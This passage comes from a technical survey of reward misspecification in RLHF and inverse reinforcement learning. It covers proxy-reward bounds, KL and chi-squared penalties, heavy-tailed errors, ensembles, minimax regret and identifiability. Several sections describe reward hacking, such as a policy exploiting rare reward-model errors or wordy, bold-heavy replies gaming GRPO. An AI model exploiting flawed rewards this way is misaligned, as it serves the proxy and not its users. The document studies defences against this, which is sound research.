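where C is a constant, B limits the length of θ, and γ depends on the range of the rewards. The last factor measures how well the comparisons cover the best policy. They need not cover the bad policies, because the penalty already discourages those. The same bound holds against any other policy in place of π\*, so if the comparisons don't cover the best policy, the learner still competes with the best one they do cover.

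The bound is less reassuring with realistic numbers. Liu and colleagues list 4,096 features for the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model, so with a million comparisons √(d/n) is 0.064. If rewards lie between −1 and 1, 1/γ is about 5, and multiplying it by √(d/n) gives 0.33. If they lie between −5 and 5, 1/γ is about 150 and the product is 9.6. That is almost the whole range of the reward, before multiplying by C and the coverage factor.

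The theory also assumes the features are fixed, while developers usually train the whole reward model. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that their algorithm may not be directly usable with a neural network. They suggest that penalties for moving away from the reference policy, such as those OpenAI used for InstructGPT in 2022, are a rough substitute, because the labellers' comparisons cover replies close to that policy.

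### A proxy that correlates with the truth

In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan assume only that the proxy and true rewards have a correlation of r > 0 under the reference policy. The two may differ by any amount on behaviour outside that policy. In a traffic simulator, for example, average speed is a reasonable proxy for short journey times while people drive normally. But a policy that optimised speed used its cars to block the on-ramps, so traffic on the motorway flowed freely while the cars on the ramps waited indefinitely.

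To find how much true improvement a proxy gain guarantees, we first shift and scale both rewards so that each has mean 0 and standard deviation 1 under the reference policy π₀. Let g be the rescaled proxy, t the rescaled true reward, and w = π/π₀ − 1 the relative change in each reply's probability under the new policy π. If E₀ denotes the average under π₀, the proxy gain is G = E₀[wg] and the true gain is T = E₀[wt]. The chi-squared divergence, χ² = E₀[w²], is another measure of how far the policy has moved.

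Because the correlation is r, we can write t = rg + √(1 − r²)e, where e has mean 0 and standard deviation 1 and is uncorrelated with g. Therefore

T = rG + √(1 − r²) E₀[we] ≥ rG − √((1 − r²)χ²).

The last step uses the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, which implies that E₀[we] is at least −√χ². Laidlaw and colleagues' theorem has a slightly different form, T ≥ (G − √((1 − r²)χ²))/r. It follows from the same argument with g and t exchanged, and it is stronger than the first bound whenever it guarantees any improvement. We can improve on both bounds because part of w accounts for G. Only the remaining χ² − G² can contribute to E₀[we], so T ≥ rG − √((1 − r²)(χ² − G²)).

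| Lower bound on the true gain, r = 0.9 | Proxy gain 2, χ² = 4 | Proxy gain 3, χ² = 25 |
|---|---|---|
| rG − √((1 − r²)χ²) | 0.93 | 0.52 |
| Laidlaw and colleagues' form | 1.25 | 0.91 |
| using χ² − G² | 1.80 | 0.96 |

All three bounds are lower in the second case than in the first, even though the proxy gain rises from 2 to 3. The guarantee is weaker because gaining the extra proxy reward required such a large change in behaviour.

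For language models, the χ² divergence quickly becomes enormous, because by Jensen's inequality it is at least exp(KL) − 1. In an experiment described below, policies reached their best true score at KL divergences between 27 and 45. At 27, with r = 0.9, the penalty √((1 − r²)χ²) is more than 300,000 standard deviations, so the bound guarantees nothing. The theorem lets a developer avoid doing worse than the reference policy by staying where the bound is positive, but Laidlaw and colleagues say it doesn't promise that the true reward can be improved. The developer also has to know r, which requires some independent measurement of the true reward.

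The theorem suggests penalising √χ² instead of KL. The KL penalty on a reply grows with the logarithm of π/π₀, while the χ² penalty grows with the ratio itself, so it discourages replies that are very unlikely under π₀ much more. Laidlaw and colleagues tested both penalties on a language model, using a small reward model as the proxy and a larger one as the true reward. The reference policy had a true reward of 16.37. Optimising the proxy reduced this to 9.16 without a penalty, but increased it to 16.81 with the KL penalty and 16.94 with the χ² penalty. These are medians over five runs, with the best penalty strength for each method. The KL runs had a standard deviation of 0.27, which is larger than the 0.13 gap between the two penalties, so the test clearly shows that a penalty helps but not that χ² is better than KL.

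The choice of penalty matters more when a task has many steps. In a simulation of insulin treatment, a policy that gave slightly less insulin at each step stayed close to the reference policy's action probabilities, yet the patients' glucose levels ended far outside the healthy range. Penalising differences in action probabilities failed to improve on the reference policy in this simulation, but penalising differences in occupancies succeeded. The two kinds of penalty coincide for single replies, but Laidlaw and colleagues expect them to diverge for language models that use tools or hold long conversations.

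### Errors that defeat a KL penalty

By the previous section's inequality for reward errors, if the learned reward of each reply y is too high by u(y), then for any β > 0

average of u under π ≤ β · KL + β ln E₀[exp(u/β)].

For normally distributed errors with mean 0 and standard deviation s, the best choice of β reduces the right-hand side to s√(2 · KL), so a limit on KL also limits the average error. But if the errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that very large errors are common enough to make E₀[exp(u/β)] infinite for every β, the inequality doesn't limit the average error.

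Suppose that one reply in a hundred million has a learned reward that is 10,000 too high. A policy that raises the probability of this reply to one in a thousand gains 10 in average learned reward. Its KL divergence from the original policy is only about 0.01, because it behaves as before 999 times in a thousand, and the average quality of its replies barely changes. If the errors were instead normal with standard deviation 1, one reply in a hundred million would have an error above about 5.6, and the same change in policy would gain about 0.006.

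Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved that with heavy-tailed errors some policies obtain arbitrarily high learned reward while being no more useful than the reference policy, despite the KL penalty. With light-tailed errors, relaxing the penalty can make the optimal policy arbitrarily useful. For example, if the true reward and the error are independent and normally distributed, and the true reward has standard deviation 1, weighting replies by exp(r̂/β) raises the average true reward by 1/β, however large the error is. Independence is a strong condition, though. If the learned reward overrates mainly bad replies, optimisation can lower the true reward even when no error is extreme.

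Kwa and colleagues also searched for high-scoring inputs to existing reward models and found results consistent with light tails. They caution that heavy-tailed distributions are common in the real world, so future rewards may be heavy-tailed too. A search can also miss a rare error that long training would find.

### Penalising uncertainty reply by reply

A penalty on divergence treats all unfamiliar replies alike, including those that the reward model scores accurately. An alternative is to lower the learned reward only where it is uncertain. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, replace the single score of each reply with a distribution p over possible rewards. An adversary may substitute another distribution Q, at a cost of β · KL(Q‖p). The lowest total the adversary can achieve is the reply's effective reward:

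−β ln E[exp(−r/β)].

If a reply's reward is uncertain and normally distributed with mean μ and standard deviation σ, its effective reward is μ − σ²/(2β). With β = 0.5, a reply with μ = 2 and σ = 1 has an effective reward of 1.0, while one with μ = 1.7 and σ = 0.2 has 1.66. If these are the only replies and the reference policy gives them equal probability, a policy trained on the means with the same β would choose the first reply 65% of the time. A policy trained on the effective rewards would choose it 21% of the time.

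For simplicity, Hahami and colleagues use the same β in the formula for the adversary and for the penalty on the policy, but they say the two can differ. Pessimism is also a choice. Their Bayesian derivation from the same distribution gives β ln E[exp(r/β)], or μ + σ²/(2β) in the normal case, which makes uncertain replies more attractive. Maximising average J uses μ and ignores the uncertainty. The distribution alone doesn't determine which of the three the developer should use.

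In practice, the distribution often comes from an ensemble, a group of separately trained reward models. Coste and colleagues proposed three ways to combine their scores: the mean, the minimum, and the mean minus a multiple of the variance. Hahami and colleagues show that all three are versions of the effective reward. The effective reward approaches the mean as β becomes very large and the minimum as β goes to zero. If the uncertainty is normally distributed, it exactly equals the mean minus a multiple of the variance.

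With other distributions, the variance rule can rank one reply below another even when every reward model scores it higher. Suppose two reward models give one reply 0.1 and 4.1, and both give another reply 0. The first reply's scores have mean 2.1 and variance 4, so with β = 0.5 the variance rule gives it −1.9 and ranks it below the second. The exact formula gives it 0.45. But the exact formula is sensitive to a single low score, and a small ensemble gives little information about the distribution's shape. With five models, even the estimated variance has a relative error of about 71%. Hahami and colleagues therefore recommend the variance rule as the default.

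An ensemble measures how much its reward models disagree, which may be much less than how wrong they are. If labellers tended to favour long replies, five reward models trained on their choices may all overrate a long reply by 2. Their scores then have almost no variance, so none of the three rules corrects the error. Hahami and colleagues cite Eisenstein and colleagues, who found that ensembles reduce reward hacking but their members can share failures, and that using the minimum score can do worse than using the mean when the ensemble is small or its members are too similar.

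In *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) train one reward model instead of an ensemble. The model predicts several quantiles of the reward, and they use the median as the score. The quantiles also give an interval for each reply, which they calibrate on separate data with known rewards, a technique called conformal prediction. With 999 calibration examples and a target of 90%, they find how wide a band of quantiles each example needs to include its known reward, and use the 900th smallest width for new replies. If a new reply is drawn in the same way as the calibration examples, the width it needs is equally likely to have any rank among the 1,000, so the interval contains its reward at least 90% of the time.

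This guarantee needs no assumption about the shape of the errors, but it does require new replies to come from the same distribution as the calibration examples. Training a policy breaks that condition because it steers the policy towards replies that were rare in the old distribution. The 90% is also an overall figure and may not hold for each kind of reply. If 5% of replies are strange and the interval is wrong for all of them, overall coverage can still exceed 90%. Pan and colleagues also prove a result for individual replies, but it requires a large amount of data, accurate quantiles and the same distribution for calibration and use.

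Pan and colleagues use the intervals to modify GRPO, a training method that samples a group of replies to each prompt and compares their scores with the group's mean. In one example, a prompt asks for a brief tip. A good reply scores 8, and a wordy one full of bold type scores 20, raising the mean of the four replies to 9. GRPO then makes the good reply less likely and the wordy one much more likely. Giving less weight to replies with wide intervals reduces this effect if the wordy reply's interval is wide. They report less reward hacking than with standard GRPO on three preference datasets.

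### What reply-by-reply pessimism loses

These methods adjust the score of each reply before the optimiser combines them into a policy, whereas Zhu and colleagues penalise the policy's J as a whole. The difference matters in the three-action example, where R1 gives 10 for a, 0 for b and 5 for c, and R2 gives 0, 6 and 4. Taking the minimum for each action gives 0, 0 and 4, so the agent always takes c and its lowest J is 4. The maximin policy mixes c with some b and guarantees 4.29, because b scores 6 under R2, where c scores lowest. Taking each action's minimum separately loses this information.

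Adjusting each reply's reward separately also ignores that independent errors cancel. Suppose that each of 100 equally common prompts has a safe reply worth 1 and a riskier one with μ = 1.5 and σ = 1. With β = 0.5, the riskier reply has an effective reward of 0.5, so training favours the safe reply to every prompt. But if the errors are independent, always giving the riskier reply has an average J of 1.5 with a standard deviation of 0.1, and is almost certainly better. If all 100 errors are the same, the standard deviation stays at 1 and the riskier policy has a 31% chance of being worse. The right amount of caution therefore depends on how errors are related across prompts, and a separate σ for each reply doesn't include that information.

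Like maximin, reply-by-reply pessimism is sensitive to the unknown constants in fitted rewards. For example, adding 5 to R1 makes the agent take b instead of c, whether it uses the minimum or the variance rule with β = 0.5. Developers can rescale each model's scores to a common average and spread, but this doesn't remove a constant that differs from prompt to prompt. To remove it, they could have every model score the same set of replies to a prompt, then subtract each model's average for that set from its scores.

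### Optimising the largest regret

Constants cancel in regret, and *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Wang, Liu and Blanchet, May 2026) applies minimax regret to language models. For each prompt, the errors in the learned rewards of all possible replies may add up to at most δ in absolute size. Minimax regret was hard to compute over a general polytope, but this set has a simple worst case. Against a rival that always gives reply i, the adversary does best to spend all of δ on raising the reward of i. The rival gives that reply with probability 1 and the policy with probability πᵢ, so the regret rises by δ(1 − πᵢ). The policy's largest regret is therefore

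δ + maxᵢ (r̂ᵢ − δπᵢ) − Σⱼ πⱼr̂ⱼ.

The best policy has a form that Wang and colleagues call water-filling. It uses a threshold τ that falls as δ grows. Each reply other than the top one gets probability (r̂ᵢ − τ)/δ if its learned reward r̂ᵢ exceeds τ, and zero otherwise. The top reply gets the remaining probability.

The paper compares this with maximising the lowest J. For the same set, that means maximising Σⱼ πⱼr̂ⱼ − δ maxᵢ πᵢ. Suppose three replies have learned rewards of 2, 1.5 and 0.

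| Total error allowed | Minimax regret | Highest worst-case J |
|---|---|---|
| δ = 1 | 0.75, 0.25, 0 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| δ = 4 | 0.54, 0.42, 0.04 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 |

With δ = 1, always giving the first reply has a maximum regret of 0.5, because the adversary can raise the second reply's reward to 2.5. The mixture reduces this to 0.375. With δ = 4, the worst-case-J policy gives the third reply as often as the first, although the learned rewards provide no reason to.

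Wang and colleagues prove that if the learned reward ranks the replies to a prompt correctly, the minimax-regret policy has at least as high a true J as the worst-case-J policy. This supports their criticism of the worst-case-J policy, but it isn't evidence that minimax regret protects the model, because when the ranking is correct, always giving the top-ranked reply is better than either policy.

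There are too many possible replies to list, so the training algorithm samples 16 per prompt. It adds a bonus to replies with a high learned reward but a low probability, which stops the policy from concentrating too much on one reply. A smooth version divides the bonus among the sampled replies, and a hard version gives it all to one. The smooth version used in the main comparison also increases δ as the policy moves away from the reference policy, on the grounds that the inequality for reward errors allows a larger average error at a higher KL. Because of these approximations, and because one network has to answer all prompts, the exact results describe the target of the training but don't guarantee its outcome.

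The main experiment trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a model with about half a billion parameters, for 300 updates. The proxy reward model had about 184 million parameters, and a different, larger reward model acted as judge. The table gives each method's largest improvement in average score over the starting model at any point in training. PPO is a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that, like GRPO, optimises the learned reward without correcting for its uncertainty.

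| Method | Peak judge score | KL at the peak |
|---|---|---|
| Minimax regret, smooth | 1.43 | 32.5 |
| GRPO | 1.27 | 38.8 |
| PPO | 1.20 | 27.2 |
| Minimax regret, hard | 1.17 | 29.1 |
| Ensemble, mean minus variance | 1.00 | 36.2 |
| Ensemble, mean | 0.94 | 33.3 |
| Worst-case J | 0.79 | 33.3 |

The smooth regret method has the highest peak, and worst-case J does worse than using no protection. Both ensembles also fall below plain GRPO and PPO, but their five members were different networks from the proxy and mostly much smaller, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of combining scores. The hard version, which follows the theory more directly, is also below GRPO. This suggests that much of the advantage comes from the smoothing and the changing δ.

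Several features of the test limit what we can conclude from it. The judge is a reward model, not a group of people. It also labelled the 20,000 comparisons used to adjust the proxy, and Wang and colleagues used its scores to choose the settings of their method. Each method is scored at its peak, which a developer couldn't locate without a judge. None of the methods had a KL penalty, which is the usual protection, so the test doesn't compare regret optimisation with it.

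The benefit also depends on the quality of the proxy. In the main test, the proxy and the judge agreed on 85.7% of pairs of replies. With another proxy, which agreed with the judge on 95.2% of pairs, the methods gave similar results because there was little error to guard against.

Wang and colleagues call a KL penalty a last-resort hedge, because it limits how far the policy moves while training still optimises the same flawed reward. They point to recent projects that successfully trained reasoning models without one. At least one of these projects used rule-based rewards, which don't have the errors of a reward model fitted to human choices, so its success is weak evidence that a learned reward is safe to optimise without a penalty.

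OpenAI reported using a penalty for leaving the reference policy when it trained InstructGPT. It is unclear whether any developer uses ensembles, effective rewards or regret optimisation on its strongest models. The half-billion-parameter experiment can't show how well regret optimisation would work on a model hundreds of times larger, because the larger model may find errors in the reward that the small one would miss.

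## Which further information reduces the possible loss?

A designer who finds the smallest worst-case regret too large needs more information about the reward, but not all information reduces that regret. In the three-action example, suppose a labeller says that always taking c is better than taking a with probability 0.4 and b otherwise. Always taking c has an expected return J of 5 under R1 and 4 under R2, while the mixed policy has 4 and 3.6. Both candidate rewards are consistent with this answer, so the minimax regret stays at 3.33. If the labeller says instead that a is better than c, only R1 is consistent with the answer and the regret falls to zero.

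### Asking about the rewards that matter

Regan and Boutilier choose questions by their likely effect on regret. Each reward has a lower and an upper bound, and the operator answers yes-or-no questions, such as "Is the reward for running fast at least 6.5?" The number in the question is midway between the two bounds, so either answer halves the interval. An operator who struggles with numbers can instead choose between a certain outcome and a gamble, which is a standard method in decision analysis.

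The method repeats these steps:

1. Compute the minimax-regret policy for the current bounds, along with the reward and the rival policy that give it its largest regret.
2. Stop if that regret is small enough.
3. Multiply the width of each reward's interval by its occupancy under the chosen policy or the rival, whichever is larger.
4. Ask about the reward with the highest product, and update its bounds.

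For example, suppose the machine's reward for running fast lies between 4 and 9, and its reward for waiting lies between −12 and −2. Repairing has a reward of −2, so neither the minimax-regret policy nor its rival ever waits, and waiting scores zero. Running fast scores up to 5 × 1.6 = 8, so the operator gets a question about running fast. A simpler rule that always halves the widest interval would start with waiting.

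If the reward is at least 6.5, running fast is best under every remaining candidate, so one question is enough, but if the reward is 4.1, the operator has to answer five questions.

| Question: is the reward at least… | Answer | Remaining interval | Minimax regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| (before any question) | | 4 to 9 | 0.38 |
| 6.5 | no | 4 to 6.5 | 0.36 |
| 5.25 | no | 4 to 5.25 | 0.32 |
| 4.63 | no | 4 to 4.63 | 0.24 |
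| 4.31 | no | 4 to 4.31 | 0.08 |
| 4.16 | no | 4 to 4.16 | 0 |

One question about 4.25, the value at which running fast and running slowly are equally good, would have been enough to choose between them. The midpoint rule does not depend on where the best policy changes.

The regret-based rule still worked well in tests. In the 20 random problems from earlier, each with 50 unknown rewards, minimax regret reached zero after fewer than 100 questions on average. The policy was already close to optimal after fewer than 50, and the remaining questions mainly proved it. Most rewards were never asked about, while a few were asked about as many as eight times. At the end, the intervals still had 67.8% of their original total length. Halving the widest interval each time reduced this to 15.6%, but regret fell more slowly.

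Regan and Boutilier also combined maximin with the same rule for choosing questions. Maximin optimises worst-case J, but after the first few questions the minimax-regret method had the better worst-case J because its questions had removed more of the relevant uncertainty.

The difference was larger in the problem of allocating computing resources, where two servers share three units of resource as demand changes. A server must run an intensive simulation to answer each question. Regret fell almost to zero after 200 questions, which concerned only about 12% of the 900 state-action pairs. With maximin, the questions covered 68% of the pairs.

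The simulated user in these tests never made a mistake. A real operator might confuse a reward with the return that follows it. A repair earns −2, but the best return from a broken machine is 1.6, so an operator who thinks about the long run could say that the reward for a repair is above zero. Regan and Boutilier acknowledge that their method doesn't deal with this confusion. A wrong answer removes the true reward from the set, so the later regret bounds no longer apply to it.

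### Measuring what the feedback is worth

Lazzati and Metelli define the uninformativeness of feedback as the smallest worst-case loss that it allows in a given use. If L(R, x) is the loss from choosing x when R is the true reward, the uninformativeness is

min over x of max over R of L(R, x),

where R ranges over all rewards that fit the feedback. When the use is to find a good policy, this is the minimax regret, which in the three-action example drops from 3.33 to 0 once the designer learns which reward is true. More feedback can't increase the uninformativeness, provided the feedback is correct, because it only removes candidates.

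The same feedback can be informative for one use and not for another.

| Use | Best choice | Uninformativeness |
|---|---|---|
| choose a policy | c 2/3, a 1/3 | regret of 3.33 |
| estimate how much better c is than a | −0.5 | error of 4.5 |
| estimate how much better c is than a mixture of a (0.4) and b (0.6) | 0.7 | error of 0.3 |
| estimate the reward itself | 5 for a, 3 for b, 4.5 for c | Euclidean distance of 5.85 |

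The best estimate of the reward is halfway between R1 and R2. Lazzati and Metelli point out that such an estimate may not fit the feedback. It also works poorly for choosing a policy here, because optimising it allows a regret of 6. A designer who knows how the reward will be used should therefore measure the loss in that use instead of trying to estimate the reward as closely as possible.

We can also use the measure to compare questions before asking them. For the machine with a reward of 4 to 9 for running fast, the question about 6.5 could leave a minimax regret of 0.36, but the question about 4.25 leaves none, whatever the answer. Comparing every possible question this way would require many minimax-regret calculations, so Regan and Boutilier's quicker score is appealing.

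### Comparing two given policies

Lazzati and Metelli's algorithm, Rob-ReL, estimates how much better one given policy is than another. It accepts demonstrations by experts whose expected return is at most t below the optimum, and noiseless comparisons of trajectories or policies. The feedback can come from several environments.

Rob-ReL searches the rewards that fit the feedback for the largest difference in J (M) and the smallest (m). The best estimate of the difference is the midpoint, (M + m)/2, and the uninformativeness is (M − m)/2. Both searches are convex problems, because the difference in J is linear in the reward and the rewards that fit form a convex set. The algorithm alternates between changing the reward to push the difference up or down and changing the penalties for violating the conditions set by the feedback.

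Rob-ReL estimates a policy's occupancies by counting visits in recorded trajectories. Unlike comparisons, demonstrations also require it to explore the expert's environment, because it must estimate the best attainable J there to check that the expert is within t of the optimum.

With probability at least 1 − δ, the error of the estimate is at most the uninformativeness plus ε. Apart from constants and logarithmic factors, the number of trajectories needed from each policy is at most

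SAH⁵ · ln(1/δ) / (ε²ξ²),

for S states, A actions and H steps. At least one reward must satisfy every condition from the feedback with a margin of ξ. This excludes experts described as exactly optimal (t = 0), because no reward can put an expert above the optimum. The bound is also very large. With 12 states, 3 actions, 5 steps and ε = ξ = 0.1, SAH⁵/(ε²ξ²) is about 1.1 billion. The theorem shows that the data requirement grows polynomially, but it doesn't give a practical sample size.

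The experiment used a problem of that size, a three-lane road with three kinds of object that a person called Alice values at 0.7, 0.1 and 0.2. The task was to estimate how much she prefers always steering right to always steering left, a true difference of 0.39. Six demonstrations and comparisons were consistent with any difference from −0.62 to 1.02, so Rob-ReL estimated 0.2, with a possible error of up to 0.82. An estimate based on an arbitrary reward that fit the feedback could have been wrong by as much as 1.64. Lazzati and Metelli supplied the exact policies and transition probabilities, so the experiment didn't test the sample guarantee.

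The range includes zero, so the feedback doesn't show which policy Alice prefers. Knowing the two ends of the range is still enough to hedge between these two policies by steering right with probability 0.62, which keeps the regret relative to the better one below 0.4. Rob-ReL doesn't do the hard part of computing minimax regret, which planning in general requires: comparing each policy with the best policy for each possible reward.

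### Combining different kinds of data

Two data sources complement each other if each can distinguish some pair of rewards that the other can't. Skalse and colleagues prove that using both such sources leaves strictly less ambiguity than using either alone.

In the earlier example, a noiseless labeller could rank three trajectories without showing whether the middle one was worth 1 or 2 on a scale from 0 to 3. The safe action leads to the middle trajectory, and the risky action is equally likely to lead to the worst or the best. If an optimal expert chooses the risky action, the middle trajectory is worth at most 1.5, which rules out 2. The expert's choice alone wouldn't show which of the two risky outcomes was better, but the labeller and the expert together provide enough information to determine both the ranking and the better action.

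A further source of information often adds nothing. For instance, a learner with unlimited noisy comparisons of complete trajectories can already predict how a Boltzmann-rational expert behaves in the same environment, so recordings of that expert would add no information about the reward. Skalse and colleagues find that most common sources leave similar ambiguity when the environment is fixed, and they suggest collecting data from several environments.

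### Observing behaviour in several environments

Someone who runs a machine fast may like speed or may not mind breakdowns. If the machine becomes less likely to break, the change in how often the person runs it fast will depend on which of these is true.

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, analysed experts who maximise J plus an entropy bonus. They assume that the reward depends only on the state and the action. Every reward that explains such an expert's policy then has the form

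R(s, a) = (1/β) ln π(a | s) + v(s) − γ Σ P(s' | s, a) v(s'),

where v can be any function of states. It represents the expert's return from each state, including the bonus, and the policy says nothing about it. One environment therefore leaves one unknown number per state. The same formula holds for a Boltzmann-rational expert if we replace the first term with the advantage of the action and let v be the best return without a bonus.

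For the machine, v has two entries. Raising both by the same amount adds the same constant to every reward, which doesn't matter, so the learner is missing only the difference in return between a working machine and a broken one. The shaped reward from earlier, with averages of 2 for running fast, 1 for running slowly, 0 for repairing and −2 for waiting, implies the wrong difference but predicts the same behaviour as the original reward. With β = 1, a Boltzmann-rational expert runs the machine fast 65% of the time under both.

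Suppose the same expert operates a sturdier machine, which breaks with probability 1/4 instead of 1/2. The expert runs it fast 77% of the time under the original reward, but would do so 69% of the time under the shaped reward, which still gives 2 for every fast step. The learner can therefore reject the shaped reward. It can also calculate the missing difference between the returns. The advantage of running slowly changes from −0.6 on the original machine to −1.22 on the sturdier one, and solving the equations for both machines shows that the difference is 9 times the size of this change, or 5.6. This matches the correct returns, which are 7.2 and 1.6.

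### When the reward becomes identifiable

Two environments fail to identify the reward when the same change to it is invisible in both. In other words, there are functions w and w̃, neither of them constant, for which

w(s) − γ Σ P(s' | s, a) w(s') = w̃(s) − γ̃ Σ P̃(s' | s, a) w̃(s')

for every state and action, where the tilde marks the second environment. If no such pair exists, Cao and colleagues prove that the two policies determine the reward up to an added constant, provided that some reward fits both. On the two machines, running slowly and waiting have the same consequences, which forces w and w̃ to be equal. Running fast has different consequences, and this forces w to have the same value in both states, so only a constant is left.

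Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned this condition into a test a computer can run. They put the coefficients of w and w̃ in a matrix with one row for each state and action and two columns for each state. The reward is identifiable up to a constant exactly when the matrix has rank 2S − 1, where S is the number of states. The matrix for the two machines has rank 3, as required. The test also works for two experts in the same environment who discount the future differently. On the original machine, any two different discount factors would be enough.

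A second environment can also expose a wrong model of the expert. The percentages from the original machine fitted a Boltzmann-rational expert and an entropy-maximising one equally well. But no single reward explains the percentages from both machines if the expert is entropy-maximising.

*Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Jiang and Singh, 2017) shows how quickly a learner can identify a reward if it can design the tasks. The paper assumes that the human acts optimally and that each state has an unknown reward between −1 and 1, to which each task adds a known reward. In the tasks the learner designs, the human can stay in the current state forever or move to a reference state that earns 0. Staying shows that the unknown reward plus the known one is at least zero, and leaving shows that it is at most zero. By adjusting the known rewards, the learner halves the range of possible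 rewards for every state with each demonstration. Seven demonstrations determine all the rewards to within 0.01, however many states there are.

These are bound queries that the human answers by acting, but few people work in environments that a learner can redesign at will. When the learner can choose only from a restricted set of environments, *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), an earlier paper by Amin and Singh, proposes a greedy method that picks a limited number of them to reveal close to the maximum information.

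### What remains open even then

If the learner doesn't know β, the scale of the reward remains unknown, as well as the added constant. Observing an optimal expert doesn't reveal the scale either, unless the tasks include known rewards, as in Amin and colleagues' method. Without the scale, the learner can find the best policy but can't tell how much return a mistake would lose.

If the reward may depend on the next state, observing experts who share a discount factor can't reveal a shaping potential, no matter how many environments they are observed in. But an agent with the same discount factor doesn't need to know the potential to choose a policy.

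Rolland and colleagues prove that no number of experts can identify the reward when part of the state, such as the weather, evolves independently of everything else. An extra reward on rainy days adds the same amount to every policy's J, so the experts' behaviour can't reveal it. Ignoring it causes no regret as long as the agent can't influence the weather.

Estimation errors are a more serious problem. If the learner's figure of 77% for the sturdier machine is off by one percentage point, its estimate of the missing difference changes by about 0.5. If that machine broke 49% of the time, the multiplier would be 249 instead of 9, and a one-point error would change the estimate by about 11. Cao and colleagues therefore stress that the equations must not be too sensitive to errors. Rolland and colleagues warn that the rank test can mislead when the transition probabilities are estimates. A learner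 that estimates 49% for a machine that breaks half the time would conclude that its two environments differ when they are identical.

### Limiting mistakes without identifying the reward

Amin and colleagues also consider a learner that can't choose its tasks. The learner proposes a policy for each task, and the human demonstrates a better one only if the regret is above ε. If the same task keeps returning, the learner may never identify the reward, but it can copy the first demonstration and make no further mistakes.

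For changing tasks, their algorithm keeps an ellipsoid that contains the true reward and plans for the reward at its centre. When the human corrects it, the human's policy is better under the true reward but no better under the centre. This rules out half of the ellipsoid, and the algorithm draws the smallest ellipsoid around the other half. It never rules out rewards within ε/2 of the true one, so the shrinking has to stop, and the number of mistakes is at most

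2d(d + 1) ln(4√d/ε),

where d is one less than the number of states. For 11 states and ε = 0.1, with J scaled to lie within the range of the rewards, this comes to about 1,065 mistakes over any sequence of tasks, however long. Amin and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, the number of mistakes must grow at least in proportion to d ln(1/ε), whatever algorithm the learner uses. A human who corrects the learner may therefore need a lot of patience in a large environment, unless a few features determine the reward, in which case d is the number of features.

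## What if the true reward is outside the set, or the environment changes?

A worst-case guarantee holds only for rewards in the ambiguity set and only in the environment the designer computed it for. Either condition can fail without any sign in the data. A learner that misunderstands an expert may build a set that excludes the true reward, and rewards that agree in one environment may conflict in another.

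### How a wrong model excludes the true reward

Suppose the machine's operator knows every reward except the one for repairs, and tries to infer it from an expert who always runs the machine slowly. The operator plans with γ = 1/2 and assumes the expert does too. Running slowly is then optimal only if a repair costs at least 5, so the operator's set contains costs of 5 and above. The slow policy is optimal under all of them, so its largest regret over the set is zero.

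But suppose the expert cares more about the future and has a discount factor of 0.9. Running slowly is then best for the expert whenever a repair costs at least 1.44, so the true cost could be 2. At that cost, the slow policy has a regret of 1.2 at the operator's discount factor, although its regret was guaranteed to be zero. More recordings wouldn't expose the mistake, because every cost in the set already fits the expert's behaviour perfectly.

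A good fit to a person's behaviour is weak evidence for a model. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) notes that any policy that takes every action with positive probability is the entropy-maximising policy for some reward, which need not be the person's actual reward.

Raters can mislead a learner in a similar way. Suppose R1 from the three-action example is true, so a is worth 10 and c is worth 5. A rater who overlooks a chooses c. If the learner assumes the rater considered all three actions, it infers that c is at least as good as a. It then always takes c, which has a regret of 5. Skalse and Abate cite work by Freedman, Shah and Dragan, who found that such mistakes about the available options can be catastrophic.

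People also depart systematically from the standard models. They tend to weigh losses more heavily than gains, and their discounting often fits a hyperbola better than a fixed factor γ per step. Skalse and Abate cite experiments by Chan and colleagues in which wrong models led to large errors in the inferred reward, and better models reduced them. A learner could try to infer the model and the reward together, but the same behaviour fits many combinations of the two. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that a preference for simple explanations doesn't generally solve this. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) proposes observing people on tasks whose rewards the designer already knows, which provides independent evidence of how they act on a reward.

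### Which modelling errors are harmless

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, worked out exactly which errors a model is robust to. Let f be the learner's model, which maps a reward to a predicted policy, and let g map a reward to the expert's actual policy. With unlimited data, the learner finds a reward R' for which f(R') = g(R\*), where R\* is the true reward. The model f is ε-robust to g if every such R' is within distance ε of R\*. This must also hold when the expert behaves as f predicts, and every policy g produces must be one that f predicts for some reward.

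The STARC distance used here runs from 0, for two rewards that rank policies the same way, to 1, for two that rank them in reverse order. A distance of 0.5 corresponds to an angle of 60° between the two rewards in standard form.

For the Boltzmann and entropy-maximising models, an error is tolerable exactly when the expert behaves as the model predicts for some reward within ε of the true one. This is sufficient because the learned reward and that nearby reward predict the same policy, so under these models they also rank all policies the same way. The learned reward is therefore as close to the true one as the nearby reward is. A designer would have trouble checking this condition, because it concerns what the expert would do under every possible reward.

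Skalse and Abate obtain simpler answers by asking when the learned reward has exactly the right optimal policies, or exactly the right policy order.

| Learner's model | Errors that preserve the optimal policies | Errors that preserve the policy order |
|---|---|---|
| Boltzmann-rational | any, if the expert sometimes takes every action and takes the optimal ones most often | only a wrong β |
| Entropy-maximising | a wrong entropy weight, and others with no simple description | only a wrong entropy weight |
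| Optimal | none | none |

For example, suppose an expert runs the machine fast 60% of the time and repairs it 70% of the time, instead of the 65% and 94% that the Boltzmann model predicts for β = 1. The learner still finds that "fast, then repair" is the best policy. But it calculates a regret of 0.81 for "slow" and 0.56 for "fast, then wait", when the correct figures are 1.2 and 1.87. It therefore ranks "fast, then wait" above "slow" when it should rank it below, which could matter if training ends before it reaches the best policy.

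### How a small error can have a large effect

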